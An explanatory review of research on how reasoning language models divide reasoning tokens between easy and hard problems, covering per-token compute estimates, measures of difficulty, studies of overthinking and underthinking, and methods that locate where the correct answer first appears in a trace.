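# Measuring how language models divide reasoning tokens between easy and hard problems

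## What reasoning tokens are and what a claim about their allocation says

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text before its final answer. That text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and its tokens (words or pieces of words) are reasoning tokens. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, wrote that day that they reason better but cost more and perform worse in other respects. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with weights anyone can download and traces anyone can read.

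Writing a reasoning trace uses test-time compute, which is the computation a model does while answering rather than during training. A reasoning model may write a few hundred tokens on one question and tens of thousands on the next. To find out whether the tokens go where they are needed, researchers have counted them, searched traces for the point where the right answer first appears, cut traces short to see what the model would answer, and read the network's internal state. How much they can conclude from these methods depends on how much computation a token takes and on which claim about allocation they are testing.

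### From tokens to operations

A language model generates a reasoning trace one token at a time. The network takes in all the text so far, including the question, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software samples one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The trace ends when the sampled token is the marker that closes the reasoning, and the answer is then generated the same way. A cap on output can stop this loop early, and newer products have an effort setting that shifts the typical length. Otherwise, the "allocation" of tokens to a problem is just the number generated before the closing marker, and the system need not contain a budget.

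The model generates each token with one pass through a fixed stack of layers (61 in R1), so a comma takes about as much computation as a token in the decisive step of a proof. If a problem needs more sequential work than one pass can hold, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back on later passes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that reasoning models have about the same effective depth as their base models. Their gains seem to come from longer contexts rather than deeper computation per token. This is a large part of the argument for measuring test-time compute by token count.

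The price of a pass has a simple approximation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave it for a standard transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models:

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × attention width

N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors. It is multiplied by two because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The other term is the cost of attention, the step in which the network compares the newest token with all the earlier ones, and it grows with the length of the trace. When the model is large or the context is short, the formula reduces to 2N, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also notes.

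R1 has the same mixture-of-experts architecture as V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. It has 671 billion parameters but routes each token through only about 37 billion of them, so N is 37 billion and each token takes 74 billion operations, not counting attention.

We can check this against published figures for DeepSeek-V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. Training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the forward pass alone should take a third of the total, or 83 billion. The formula also uses the attention width, which is 16,384 (128 heads of 128 dimensions each, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). It gives 74 billion plus 8 billion, or 82 billion, which is close enough to 83 billion.

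*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024) measured the length of R1's responses on three sets of mathematics problems. The easiest set, ASDIV, has 2,305 elementary-school-level word problems. The table converts the paper's averages into operations, using the response length as the context length.

| Test set | Mean tokens per response | Operations from parameters (2N) | Operations from attention |
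|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 845.0 | 63 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| GSM8K | 1,056.3 | 78 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| MATH500 | 2,704.3 | 200 trillion | 15 trillion |

An average MATH500 problem therefore drew 3.2 times the tokens of an average elementary problem and about 3.4 times the operations. It makes little difference which a researcher reports at these lengths, but it does at greater ones. In a model shaped like R1, the attention term equals the parameter term at about 37,000 tokens. According to *Gemini thinking*, part of Google's developer documentation, Gemini 4 can reason and generate up to about a million tokens in one response. Google has not published that model's architecture, but with R1's dimensions and ordinary attention, the attention term at that length would be nearly thirty times the parameter term, and a token count would badly understate the compute in the longest traces.

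The estimate uses Chen and colleagues' counts, which cover the whole response, including the final answer, and it ignores the computation needed to read the question. DeepSeek's attention works on a compressed form of the earlier tokens, which changes the arithmetic, so the attention column is only a rough guide. The number of operations is also a poor proxy for time. Zhao and colleagues explain that generating one token at a time is limited mostly by memory access, because each step has to fetch stored data about all the earlier tokens and does little arithmetic with it. Their V3 design can also draft several tokens ahead with little computation and verify them in parallel, in which case one token no longer corresponds to exactly one pass.

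Comparing token counts between models takes more care than comparing them within one model, because models differ in how much computation they do per token. On ASDIV, R1 averaged 845 tokens, about four times the 213 averaged by Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a conventional model that doesn't produce a long trace. But Qwen uses all 72 billion of its parameters for every token, which takes 144 billion operations, about twice as many as R1 uses per token. R1 therefore used only about twice as many operations in total.

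Four test sets come up throughout this literature:

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems that take a few steps of basic arithmetic, 1,319 of them in the test set.
- MATH500: 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, in seven subjects, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Researchers mostly use a harder subset, GPQA-Diamond.
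- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* shows the gap in difficulty between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, with V3 scoring 88.5% on the first and 59.1% on the second. Both use four-option questions, so a model forced to answer early can expect to be right a quarter of the time by guessing blindly.

### Four claims that often run together

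A statement such as "the model spends its reasoning where it is needed" can stand for at least four claims:

- The model writes more on hard problems.
- The model writes more than it needs on easy ones.
- The model recognises how hard a problem is and chooses its spending to match.
- The text of the trace shows what the computation was.

These need different evidence, and some of them can be true while others are false.

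To show that a model writes more on hard problems, a researcher needs token counts and a difficulty ranking that does not come from those counts. The R1 figures meet this requirement if one accepts that competition problems are harder than elementary ones. R1's own success rate would barely separate the two sets, since it solved 97.1% of ASDIV and 96.4% of MATH500. The increase in R1's token counts is compatible with skilful allocation, but it could also occur with little or no allocation. Chen and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another conventional model, on the same sets, and its average rose from 166 tokens on ASDIV to 553 on MATH500. That is a factor of 3.3, slightly more than R1's. Harder problems have longer solutions, so any model that writes out solutions will write more on them.

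To claim that a model writes more than it needs on easy problems, one has to define how much it needs. Chen and colleagues describe a model that wrote 13 solutions to 2 plus 3, and few people would say it needed the last 12. Most cases are less clear. One has to find the earliest point at which the model had the correct answer, then show that stopping at such points would not lower accuracy over the whole set of problems, including those where the model's first answer was wrong. Suppose a model spends 300 tokens checking every answer, and the check corrects 5 answers in 100. The other 95 checks look like waste only to someone who already knows the answers, so checking every answer may be worth the tokens even though most of the checks achieve nothing.

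The claim that a model recognises difficulty is much stronger, and a rising curve of token counts is only weak evidence for it. Someone doing long multiplication by hand writes more lines when the numbers have more digits, even if they never judge how hard the problem is, because they keep going until they finish. A reasoning model could work the same way, and its trace length would then follow difficulty even though the network contained no estimate of it. To test for such an estimate, an experimenter would look for a signal of difficulty in the network before the work begins, then change that signal while holding the problem fixed and see whether the trace length changes.

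Hu and colleagues survey studies with mixed findings on whether models reason more on harder problems. One study finds that reasoning models distinguish complex problems from simple ones in their early layers and adjust how much they reflect. Another finds that trace length often tracks how close a problem is to the training data, regardless of how much computation the problem requires. A third finds that effort rises with complexity but falls on the most complex problems, even with plenty of token budget left. That last pattern is hard to reconcile with a model that detects difficulty and uses more tokens in response.

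The companies make this stronger claim about their own products. In Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude "decides for itself whether to think and how much". OpenAI tells developers that its models use fewer tokens for simpler tasks and think harder on complex ones, and Google describes "dynamic thinking" that adjusts to the complexity of the request. These descriptions come from manuals and include no measurements. Anthropic also says that at medium and low effort, Claude may skip reasoning altogether on a simple request. This detail is useful because a model that has written nothing yet cannot have stopped because it was done, so the choice between some reasoning and none is a cleaner test for a judgement of difficulty than the length of a finished trace. The judgement might still rest on something shallow, such as the length of the question.

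To claim that the text shows the model's computation is to claim that the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Reading the trace cannot establish this, and models sometimes leave out what drove their answer. Testing faithfulness requires interventions, such as altering a written step to see whether the answer changes, or comparing the text with the network's internal state. Token counts are valid even when the trace is unfaithful, because the model ran the same number of passes whatever the words were. Estimates of how many tokens a problem needed are less reliable. If the network settled on an answer well before writing it, a search of the text will place the first-correct point too late and underestimate the surplus.

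### What researchers can see

The number of these claims an outsider can test depends on what the company behind a model discloses, and for the strongest commercial models this is now very little. OpenAI has hidden its reasoning tokens since o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models did not by default, according to AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model; otherwise they get an empty field. OpenAI and Google also offer summaries on request, and return the reasoning itself only in encrypted form so that a conversation can continue from it.

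All three companies report how many reasoning tokens a response used. Anthropic specifies that its figure counts the raw reasoning, not the summary, so it can be used to measure reasoning length. Counting the words in a summary would be a mistake because a longer summary doesn't necessarily mean longer reasoning.

Open-weight developers, who publish the trained network for others to run, give much more access to the reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a service for its V4 models that returns the chain of thought as ordinary text alongside the answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's open-weight gpt-oss models give access to the raw chain of thought for analysis and safety research. It adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now, and it advises against showing the raw text to end users.

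| What a researcher has | Where | What they can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts | GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 | Length against difficulty, and the effect of effort settings |
| Summaries | The same models, on request | A rough outline of the approaches tried |
| Raw traces | DeepSeek V4 through its service | Where the correct answer first appears in the text |
| The weights | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 | All of the above, plus answers forced from partial traces, edits to the trace, and readings of the activations |

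Activations are the numbers that pass between the layers while the network runs, so only someone running the network can read them. Forcing an answer from a partial trace requires less access in principle, because a company could let experimenters submit a cut-off trace through its ordinary service and have the model continue from there. Anthropic once allowed something similar, but models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject any request that supplies the beginning of the model's own answer, and the service ignores text that a user writes into an empty reasoning field. DeepSeek returns the trace but, in a conversation without tools, ignores earlier reasoning that a user sends back. In practice, then, this kind of experiment requires the model's weights.

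Even simple comparisons of token counts can be difficult. The obvious baseline for a reasoning model is the same model with reasoning switched off, but in some of the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning can no longer be switched off. Effort labels can also mislead. DeepSeek's published table for V4-pro shows that requests for low effort ran at high effort, with a change due in August 2026. Anyone who compared the two settings before the change would have found no difference in token use and might have attributed this to the model.

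So researchers outside the companies can properly test only one of the four claims on the strongest current systems, the claim that a model writes more on hard problems. They must test the other three on open-weight models and infer whether the results carry over to GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

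## Choosing a measure of difficulty and comparing token counts

Five common methods rank problems by difficulty without using token counts. Each relies on an assumption that can be wrong, and in most of them trace length can still affect the ranking.

| Measure | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark labels, such as MATH500's levels 1 to 5 | Problems that are hard for students are hard for the model | Graders may rate a problem as hard because its solution is long |
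| Puzzle size, such as the number of digits or steps | A larger puzzle takes more work for any solver | A larger puzzle also has a longer written solution, so length rises even if the model is only working through a routine |
| Pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at one problem that succeed | Attempts fail because the problem is hard | An attempt that runs into the token limit fails, so length itself can make a problem look hard |
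| Human response time | People and models find the same problems hard | Long questions take longer to read and may also draw longer traces |
| Shortest sufficient trace | The fewest tokens that still give the right answer measure the work required | The tokens come from the model's own traces, so length ends up on both sides of the comparison |

Pass rate is convenient because it needs no outside judge and measures difficulty for the model itself. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) used it in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* to study two small 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaleR and R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They sampled ten attempts per problem, called a problem easy if all ten were right and hard if all ten were wrong, and capped each attempt at about 8,000 tokens. On MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes, both models averaged more than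 6,000 tokens on wrong answers and fewer than 3,000 on right ones. The average for wrong answers is so close to the cap that many failed attempts probably reached the cap before finishing. Some problems may therefore have counted as hard because the model wrote a lot on them, which makes it harder to test whether difficulty causes length.

Human response time avoids this problem because it comes from outside the model, but it includes the time people spend reading. In a test of abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation), *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.669 between the length of an item and the time people took on it. A raw correlation between response time and token count may therefore reflect little more than question length. To control for this, the paper uses a partial correlation, which relates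 the variation in response time and token count that prompt length does not predict. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a highly significant relation remained.

Problems that take people equally long can also differ in difficulty for a model. *m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a model sees a map of a road junction and a street-level photograph taken there, and must work out which way the camera faced. At junctions with three possible directions, people took about 15 seconds whether the roads were evenly spaced or not. Gemini 3 Pro, however, got 59% right at the most symmetrical of these junctions and 73% at moderately uneven ones. A researcher who used response times to measure difficulty would have rated the two groups as equally hard. The number of possible directions was no better a guide, since all three models tested did best, relative to guessing, with three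 directions rather than two.

The shortest sufficient trace comes closest to what people usually mean by the work a problem requires. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea exact by defining the complexity κ(x) of a question x as the smallest number of elementary steps in any valid solution, where a step is one move of a fixed Turing machine (a simple idealised computer). This definition doesn't depend on any language model, but nobody can compute κ for an ordinary question, because that would mean ruling out every shorter solution. An experimenter can instead look for the shortest part of a model's trace that yields the right answer, but the result depends on the model and on how it happened to write that trace.

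### Evidence that length follows difficulty

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison with people. It compares reasoning models' token counts with human volunteers' response times on the same problems. An early version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published study covered seven. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer, and the same held for whole types of problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, took the most of both.

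The match is looser for individual puzzles. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the released data and found that, for five reasoning models, the rank correlations between trace length and human time across 400 ARC puzzles were only 0.16 to 0.30. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.) DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model, had a correlation of −0.05, though it solved so few of the puzzles that its output length may mean little. Trace length follows the human ordering within this task, but it would be a poor guide to how long people take on any particular puzzle.

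*PNAS*, which published the study, ran an exchange of letters about it in 2026. Dujmović objected that similar behaviour does not establish similar mechanisms. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the traces by running GPT-OSS-120B on six of the original tasks at several levels of effort, including one with no trace. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six. They also found that the model used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as two-digit numbers, while people took longer on the two-digit sums. In a later letter, Hu suggested that the tokens could be "performative scaffolding" rather than a record of cognitive effort.

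De Varda and colleagues replied to Dujmović that the match is a phenomenon worth explaining. They told Vankov's group that traces are linked to accuracy and capture important dimensions of a problem's complexity. In Wang's reading, De Varda and colleagues defend the pattern across problems but do not settle what produces it.

The effort experiment is better evidence about whether the model needed its tokens than about whether token counts rise with difficulty. A model could write ten times more than necessary on every problem and still write the most on the hardest. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure for tasks the model already does perfectly, and Wang left arithmetic out of the reanalysis because every reasoning model was at ceiling on it. The addition result is direct evidence against the match with people, but it comes from 12 sums, all probably easy enough for a model of that size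 to answer without writing anything. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026, a different Wang) also varied effort, using two GPT-OSS models and six tasks, and the match with human times stayed about the same at all three settings. One explanation is that the effort setting makes traces longer or shorter on all problems but mostly preserves the order of the problems by trace length.

Zhang and colleagues avoided human judgement by building problems whose order of difficulty they knew. They wrote 40 seed questions in mathematics, science, language and code, and made 30 versions of each by repeating an operation between one and thirty times. They tested ten open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 80 billion parameters, sampling eight attempts per question. With all four fields combined, the rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the mean trace length was between 0.875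 and 0.995. R1-Distill, the small model that Su and colleagues also used, had the weakest result, with correlations of 0.151 on code and −0.346 on language.

These correlations look much stronger than those for the ARC puzzles partly because Zhang and colleagues averaged over 40 questions at each level before correlating, which removes most of the variation between individual problems. The design also tends to lengthen responses at higher levels, since writing out thirty matrix updates takes more text than writing out one.

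A stricter test is whether token counts add up. Zhang and colleagues proposed a "compute law", under which an ideal reasoning model's average token count is proportional to complexity:

C(x) ≈ α × κ(x)

C(x) is the mean number of reasoning tokens on question x, and α is a constant for the model. If two questions are unrelated, the complexity of answering both should be the sum of their complexities, and the token count should be the sum of their token counts. Under a companion law, accuracy falls exponentially with complexity, so a model that solves one question 80% of the time and another 70% of the time should solve both 56% of the time.

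Zhang and colleagues tested additivity by joining 250 pairs of MATH500 problems from different subjects and comparing the tokens used on each pair with the expected number, which is the total for the two problems solved separately. The absolute differences, summed over all pairs, were 32% to 53% of the expected tokens, depending on the model. Some of this is noise, since eight attempts give only a rough average and absolute differences cannot cancel out, but the gaps are large. Models trained to control their reasoning length did little better than the others. The researchers then trained four small models on sets of correct traces chosen so that the lengths did add up. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points higher than after training on randomly chosen correct traces from the same source.

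Across the benchmark, nearly all the models wrote more tokens as the problems got harder. The Decoder's news report on this work, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, generalized from a single example. R1 did misallocate tokens in that example, writing about 300 more on a squaring question than on one that asked for a sum and then its square.

Shin and colleagues found this pattern in two large models but not in a small one. They sorted 200 of their map problems into three groups by the median time people took. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on each harder group, even as its accuracy fell from 82% to 65% and then 50%. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight reasoning model, showed a less regular increase. The small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, initially wrote long traces whose length showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 4,400 correct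 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then applied reinforcement learning. This training raised its accuracy on the full validation set from 34.3% to 43.9% and made its traces much shorter and almost the same length at every level of difficulty. A model can therefore get better at a task without writing more on the harder cases. The Gemini result needs some caution because Shin and colleagues estimated length from the reasoning in the model's output, and Google does not release Gemini's raw reasoning. They may have measured a written explanation rather than everything the model generated.

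Conventional models also write more on harder problems. The previous section showed this for Llama across two test sets, and *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found it within one benchmark, MATH. Conventional models prompted to work step by step wrote less than reasoning models on the easiest problems, but their output grew with difficulty by about the same proportion.

### What happens on problems beyond the model

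The relation between length and difficulty seems to weaken once problems are too hard for the model. Su and colleagues first looked at problems that DeepScaleR or R1-Distill always solved, and found that each model wrote more on those the other did not always solve. On MATH, DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on problems that both models always solved and 2,833 on those that only it always solved. For R1-Distill, the averages were 2,323 and 3,126.

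They then looked at problems that a model never solved. If length kept following difficulty, problems that defeated both models should draw the longest traces. They did so in only two of the four combinations of model and test set:

| Model and test set | Mean tokens, both models always failed | Mean tokens, only this model always failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 2,752 | 3,827 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH | 5,846 | 5,240 |
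| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 1,253 | 1,001 |
| R1-Distill, MATH | 6,500 | 7,387 |

In three of the four combinations, outputs were longest on problems the model solved occasionally, and shorter on those it never solved. Su and colleagues call this underthinking, and suggest that the models either fail to recognise the extra difficulty or lack the knowledge to use more tokens.

The cap may partly explain the R1-Distill result on MATH. If R1-Distill needed more than 8,000 tokens on a problem and DeepScaleR needed fewer, only R1-Distill would fail every time. R1-Distill's traces on such problems would all be close to 8,000 tokens long, so a group with many of them could be expected to average about 7,387. Testing whether R1-Distill really wrote less than usual on the problems neither model solved would require a much higher cap. Apple's experiments with puzzles, which a later section covers, found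 a similar drop at high difficulty.

### Length learned from examples

Vankov and colleagues offered an explanation for the match with human times that doesn't require the model to judge difficulty. Harder problems in the training data come with longer demonstrations, so a model may reproduce the lengths it has seen. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) had already tested a similar explanation under controlled conditions.

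One study trained a network of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. It used 500,000 training mazes, all generated by Wilson's algorithm, each paired with a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it. The record listed every grid cell that A* considered, so its length measured exactly how difficult the maze was for A*. After training, the network wrote its own record before giving a path.

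On new mazes made by the same method, the network found a valid path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces correlated with the length of the A* records. On mazes with a different structure the correlation weakened, and on one type it disappeared. On mazes with no walls, the network solved only 5 of 100 problems. On some of the easiest problems, it reached the 32,000-token limit without finding a path.

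Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how close a problem is to the training data rather than on the computation it requires. Their experiment shows that a correlation between length and difficulty can come from imitation, since the network learned to copy records that were longer for harder mazes. It gives weaker support to their warning about systems like R1, because the maze network was never trained by reinforcement learning on whether its answers were right, and it had seen only one kind of maze. Where the correlation vanished, the network was often failing at the task, and the length of a failed search may be poor evidence of how a competent model divides its effort. Still, anyone who finds a correlation on familiar benchmark problems should repeat the measurement on problems unlike those in training.

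### Differences between problems and between attempts

So far the comparisons have been between problems. A different question is whether, on one problem, the longer attempts are more likely to succeed. The two relations can have opposite signs, as in this invented example of a model that makes 20 attempts at each of two problems:

| Problem | Tokens in the attempt | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
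| Easy | 1,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Easy | 2,000 | 10 | 9 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Hard | 6,000 | 10 | 3 |

On the easy problem, the longer attempts succeed 90% of the time and the shorter ones 80%. On the hard problem, the figures are 30% and 10%. Someone choosing between two attempts at the same problem should therefore pick the longer. Across all 40 attempts, however, the correct ones average 2,333 tokens and the wrong ones 4,789, which makes it look as if long reasoning leads to mistakes. This happens only because the hard problem produces both longer attempts and more failures. Pooling the problems can also make trace length look like a good predictor of success when it only indicates which problem was attempted.

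Wang designed the reanalysis to separate difficulty registration from deliberation allocation. Difficulty registration means that a person or model spends longer on harder problems. Deliberation allocation is how they divide further work once the difficulty has appeared. Two solvers could take longest on the same problems and still differ in when they persist and when they give up.

The main data came from H-ARC, which records people's attempts at ARC puzzles. Wang combined 4,091 human attempts with traces from six open-weight reasoning models and fitted this regression:

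log(duration) = constant + β × correct + β_LRM × correct × model + solver effect + item effect + error

Duration is measured in seconds for people and in reasoning tokens for models. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "model" is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person. The solver effect adjusts for the typical duration of each model and of the human group. The item effect, or item fixed effect, gives every puzzle its own baseline, so the regression compares attempts at the same puzzle. β is the difference in log duration between successful and failed human attempts, and β_LRM is the same difference for models minus the human one.

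On H-ARC, β_LRM was −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Successful human attempts lasted longer than failed ones at the same puzzle, while for the models it was the failed attempts that were longer. When Wang fitted the groups separately, the slope was +0.24 for people and −0.23 for models. In ordinary units, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failures, and the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter. (The two slopes differ by less than 0.66 because each separate fit estimates its own puzzle baselines.)

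The human data contain the same reversal as the invented example. Within a puzzle, longer attempts succeeded more often, but across puzzles the slope was −0.54, because people finished easy puzzles faster and solved them more often. For the models, both slopes were negative, at −0.23 within puzzles and −1.21 across them. Most of the tendency for long model traces to be wrong therefore came from differences between puzzles.

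Wang's explanation is that people give up on some puzzles early and persist with others, while models keep writing when further work is unlikely to help. Records of people's actions on the grid give this some support. Among failed attempts, the median number of edits was 16 in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest. Accounting for the number of edits cut the human slope from 0.24 to 0.13.

The pattern did not hold on every problem set. On INTUIT, a set of intuitive reasoning problems, β_LRM was −0.41 and the separate slopes had the same signs as on H-ARC, although the human slope was not statistically significant. On Cortes, a set of relational reasoning problems, the separate fits gave positive slopes of +0.42 for people and +0.31 for models. Fitting both groups together on their 58 shared items changed the models' slope to −0.50 and gave an interaction of −0.97. The models' result on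 Cortes is fragile because its sign depends on the choice of baseline and each model made only five to eight errors. The only finding that holds in both fits is that people's longer attempts were more often successful.

All the model results have a more serious limit. The data contain one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the regression never compares a model's failed attempt with its own successful attempt at the same puzzle. It might instead compare a correct trace from R1 with a wrong one from another model. The puzzle baseline removes difficulty that all the solvers share, but a puzzle may be especially hard for one model, which would then write more and fail. The human data have a similar gap, because they do not identify the participants. People who put in little effort may account for many of the quick failures.

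Several groups have solved this problem by sampling repeatedly from one model. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions needed longer reasoning, but that shorter attempts at the same question did better. That analysis excluded attempts that hit the token limit, so truncation cannot explain the result. Su and colleagues ranked each problem's ten attempts by length and found the highest accuracy somewhere between the shortest and the fourth shortest, depending on the model and test set. They included truncated attempts, which would have lowered accuracy among the longest.

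For R1, the relation between trace length and accuracy varied with the problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) rescaled trace lengths separately for each problem from AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. On several problems, accuracy rose with length to a peak and then fell. On multiplication, R1 was always right for numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong beyond twelve, regardless of trace length.

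He, Zhou and colleagues found a similar division in *To Think or Not to Think* (September 2026). They had three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, repeatedly attempt problems from GSM8K and MATH500, and grouped the problems by pass rate. They measured each attempt's length relative to the correct attempts at the same problem. Length made little difference to accuracy on problems with pass rates above 0.75 or up to 0.25. On the problems in between, accuracy was highest for attempts about as long as the average correct one or slightly shorter, and lower for attempts outside that range.

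Part of this result follows from grouping problems by how often the model solves them. If a model solves a problem 98% or 2% of the time, its long and short attempts cannot differ much in accuracy. The position of the peak also needs careful interpretation. When a problem has only a few correct attempts, each one strongly affects their average length and so cannot be far from it, but the lengths of wrong attempts are not constrained in this way.

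He and colleagues have better evidence from training. They rewarded the 1.7-billion-parameter model for shorter answers as well as correct ones and compared it with the original. Its traces became shorter at every level of difficulty, and its accuracy rose on a notable share of the problems that the original had solved between a quarter and half of the time. Those problems are harder than average for the model, so a rule that gave more tokens to every harder problem would have lengthened their traces.

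## Finding where the correct answer first appears in the text

A model may reach the correct answer halfway through its response, which a total token count doesn't show. To find where the answer first appears, a researcher splits the response into candidate solutions, checks each one against the known answer, and records the position of the first correct one, called the first-correct point. The tokens after it are called surplus tokens, although some of them may have been useful for checking the answer.

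The result depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a candidate solution. It also depends on whether they report the position in tokens or as a fraction of the whole response.

### Outcome efficiency

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known search of this kind in a paper first released in December 2024. They tested R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. They counted any part of a response that explicitly contained an answer as a solution, and used another model, Llama-3.3-70B, to separate the solutions. Most responses contained two to four solutions. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the correct answer, the first solution was correct.

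If the remaining 8% of solved problems needed a later solution, stopping after the first one would lower QwQ's MATH500 score of 93.0% by about 7 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which writes only one solution, scored 86.8%. QwQ's later solutions could therefore account for its whole lead, though 7 points is an upper estimate.

To measure how much of each response came before the first-correct point, Chen and colleagues defined outcome efficiency:

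outcome efficiency = (1/N) × Σ σ × F / T

The sum runs over N problems. T is the number of tokens in the response, and F is the number up to the end of the first correct solution. σ is 1 if the response contains a correct solution and 0 otherwise. When asked for 2 plus 3, QwQ wrote 901 tokens. Its first solution was correct and took 39 tokens, so its efficiency on that question was 39/901, or 4.3%.

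A problem that the model never solves scores zero, however few tokens it used, so the formula mixes accuracy with efficiency. For a conventional model that writes a single solution, the two are equal. Llama-3.3-70B scores 75.4% on MATH500 and R1 only 51.0%, even though R1 solves far more of the problems. Dividing outcome efficiency by accuracy gives a rough correction, shown here for QwQ:

| Test set | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Outcome efficiency | Efficiency divided by accuracy |
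|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 96.9% | 742 | 41.9% | 43% |
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 773 | 50.7% | 53% |
| MATH500 | 93.0% | 2,408 | 52.3% | 56% |
| GPQA | 59.6% | 3,228 | 51.4% | 86% |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 9,481 | 38.4% | 82% |

The last column is an upper limit because σ is also 1 when a response contains a correct solution but ends with a wrong answer, and accuracy leaves those responses out. The correction still affects how to read the AIME 2024 result. AIME 2024 has the lowest outcome efficiency of the five sets, lower even than the elementary-school problems, but QwQ failed more than half of it. On the AIME problems it solved, the first correct solution may have come as much as four-fifths of the way through the response.

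### Share and amount of surplus

QwQ's outcome efficiency was lower on ASDIV than on MATH500, so surplus tokens made up a larger share of its responses to the easy problems. However, it produced more surplus tokens per problem on MATH500, about 1,150 compared with about 430 on ASDIV (surplus share multiplied by mean response length).

These figures are approximate because outcome efficiency is a mean of ratios that weights long and short responses equally. They also count every token on an unsolved problem as surplus, though these two sets had few unsolved problems. The estimate for ASDIV is close to the direct figure, in which QwQ's first solution averaged 287 of 742 tokens, leaving 455 after it.

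Chen and colleagues conclude that overthinking is particularly pronounced on simpler problems. This is true of the share of tokens that are surplus, which is probably the better measure of whether token use is out of proportion to need. But a typical competition problem has more than twice as many surplus tokens as an elementary one, so anyone trying to reduce total token use would find more to cut in each competition problem.

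On MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels and 3.0 on the two hardest, while R1's average fell from 4.6 to 3.9. Token counts still rose steadily with difficulty, because each solution to a hard problem was longer.

### Whether the later solutions add anything

Later solutions might still be useful if they approach the problem differently. To test this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o group the solutions in each response by strategy. They defined process efficiency as the share of tokens in solutions whose strategy had not appeared earlier in the response. The 13 solutions to 2 plus 3 used seven strategies, including counting objects and converting the numbers to binary, and the response's process efficiency was 35.8%. Across ASDIV, GSM8K and MATH500, average process efficiency for QwQ and R1 was between 62% and 71%.

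The second solution often repeated the first one's strategy as a check, while the third was more likely to try a new one. Process efficiency counts the repeated check as waste, but redoing a calculation by the same method can catch an error. It also ignores correctness, so it counts a new strategy as fully efficient even when that strategy fails.

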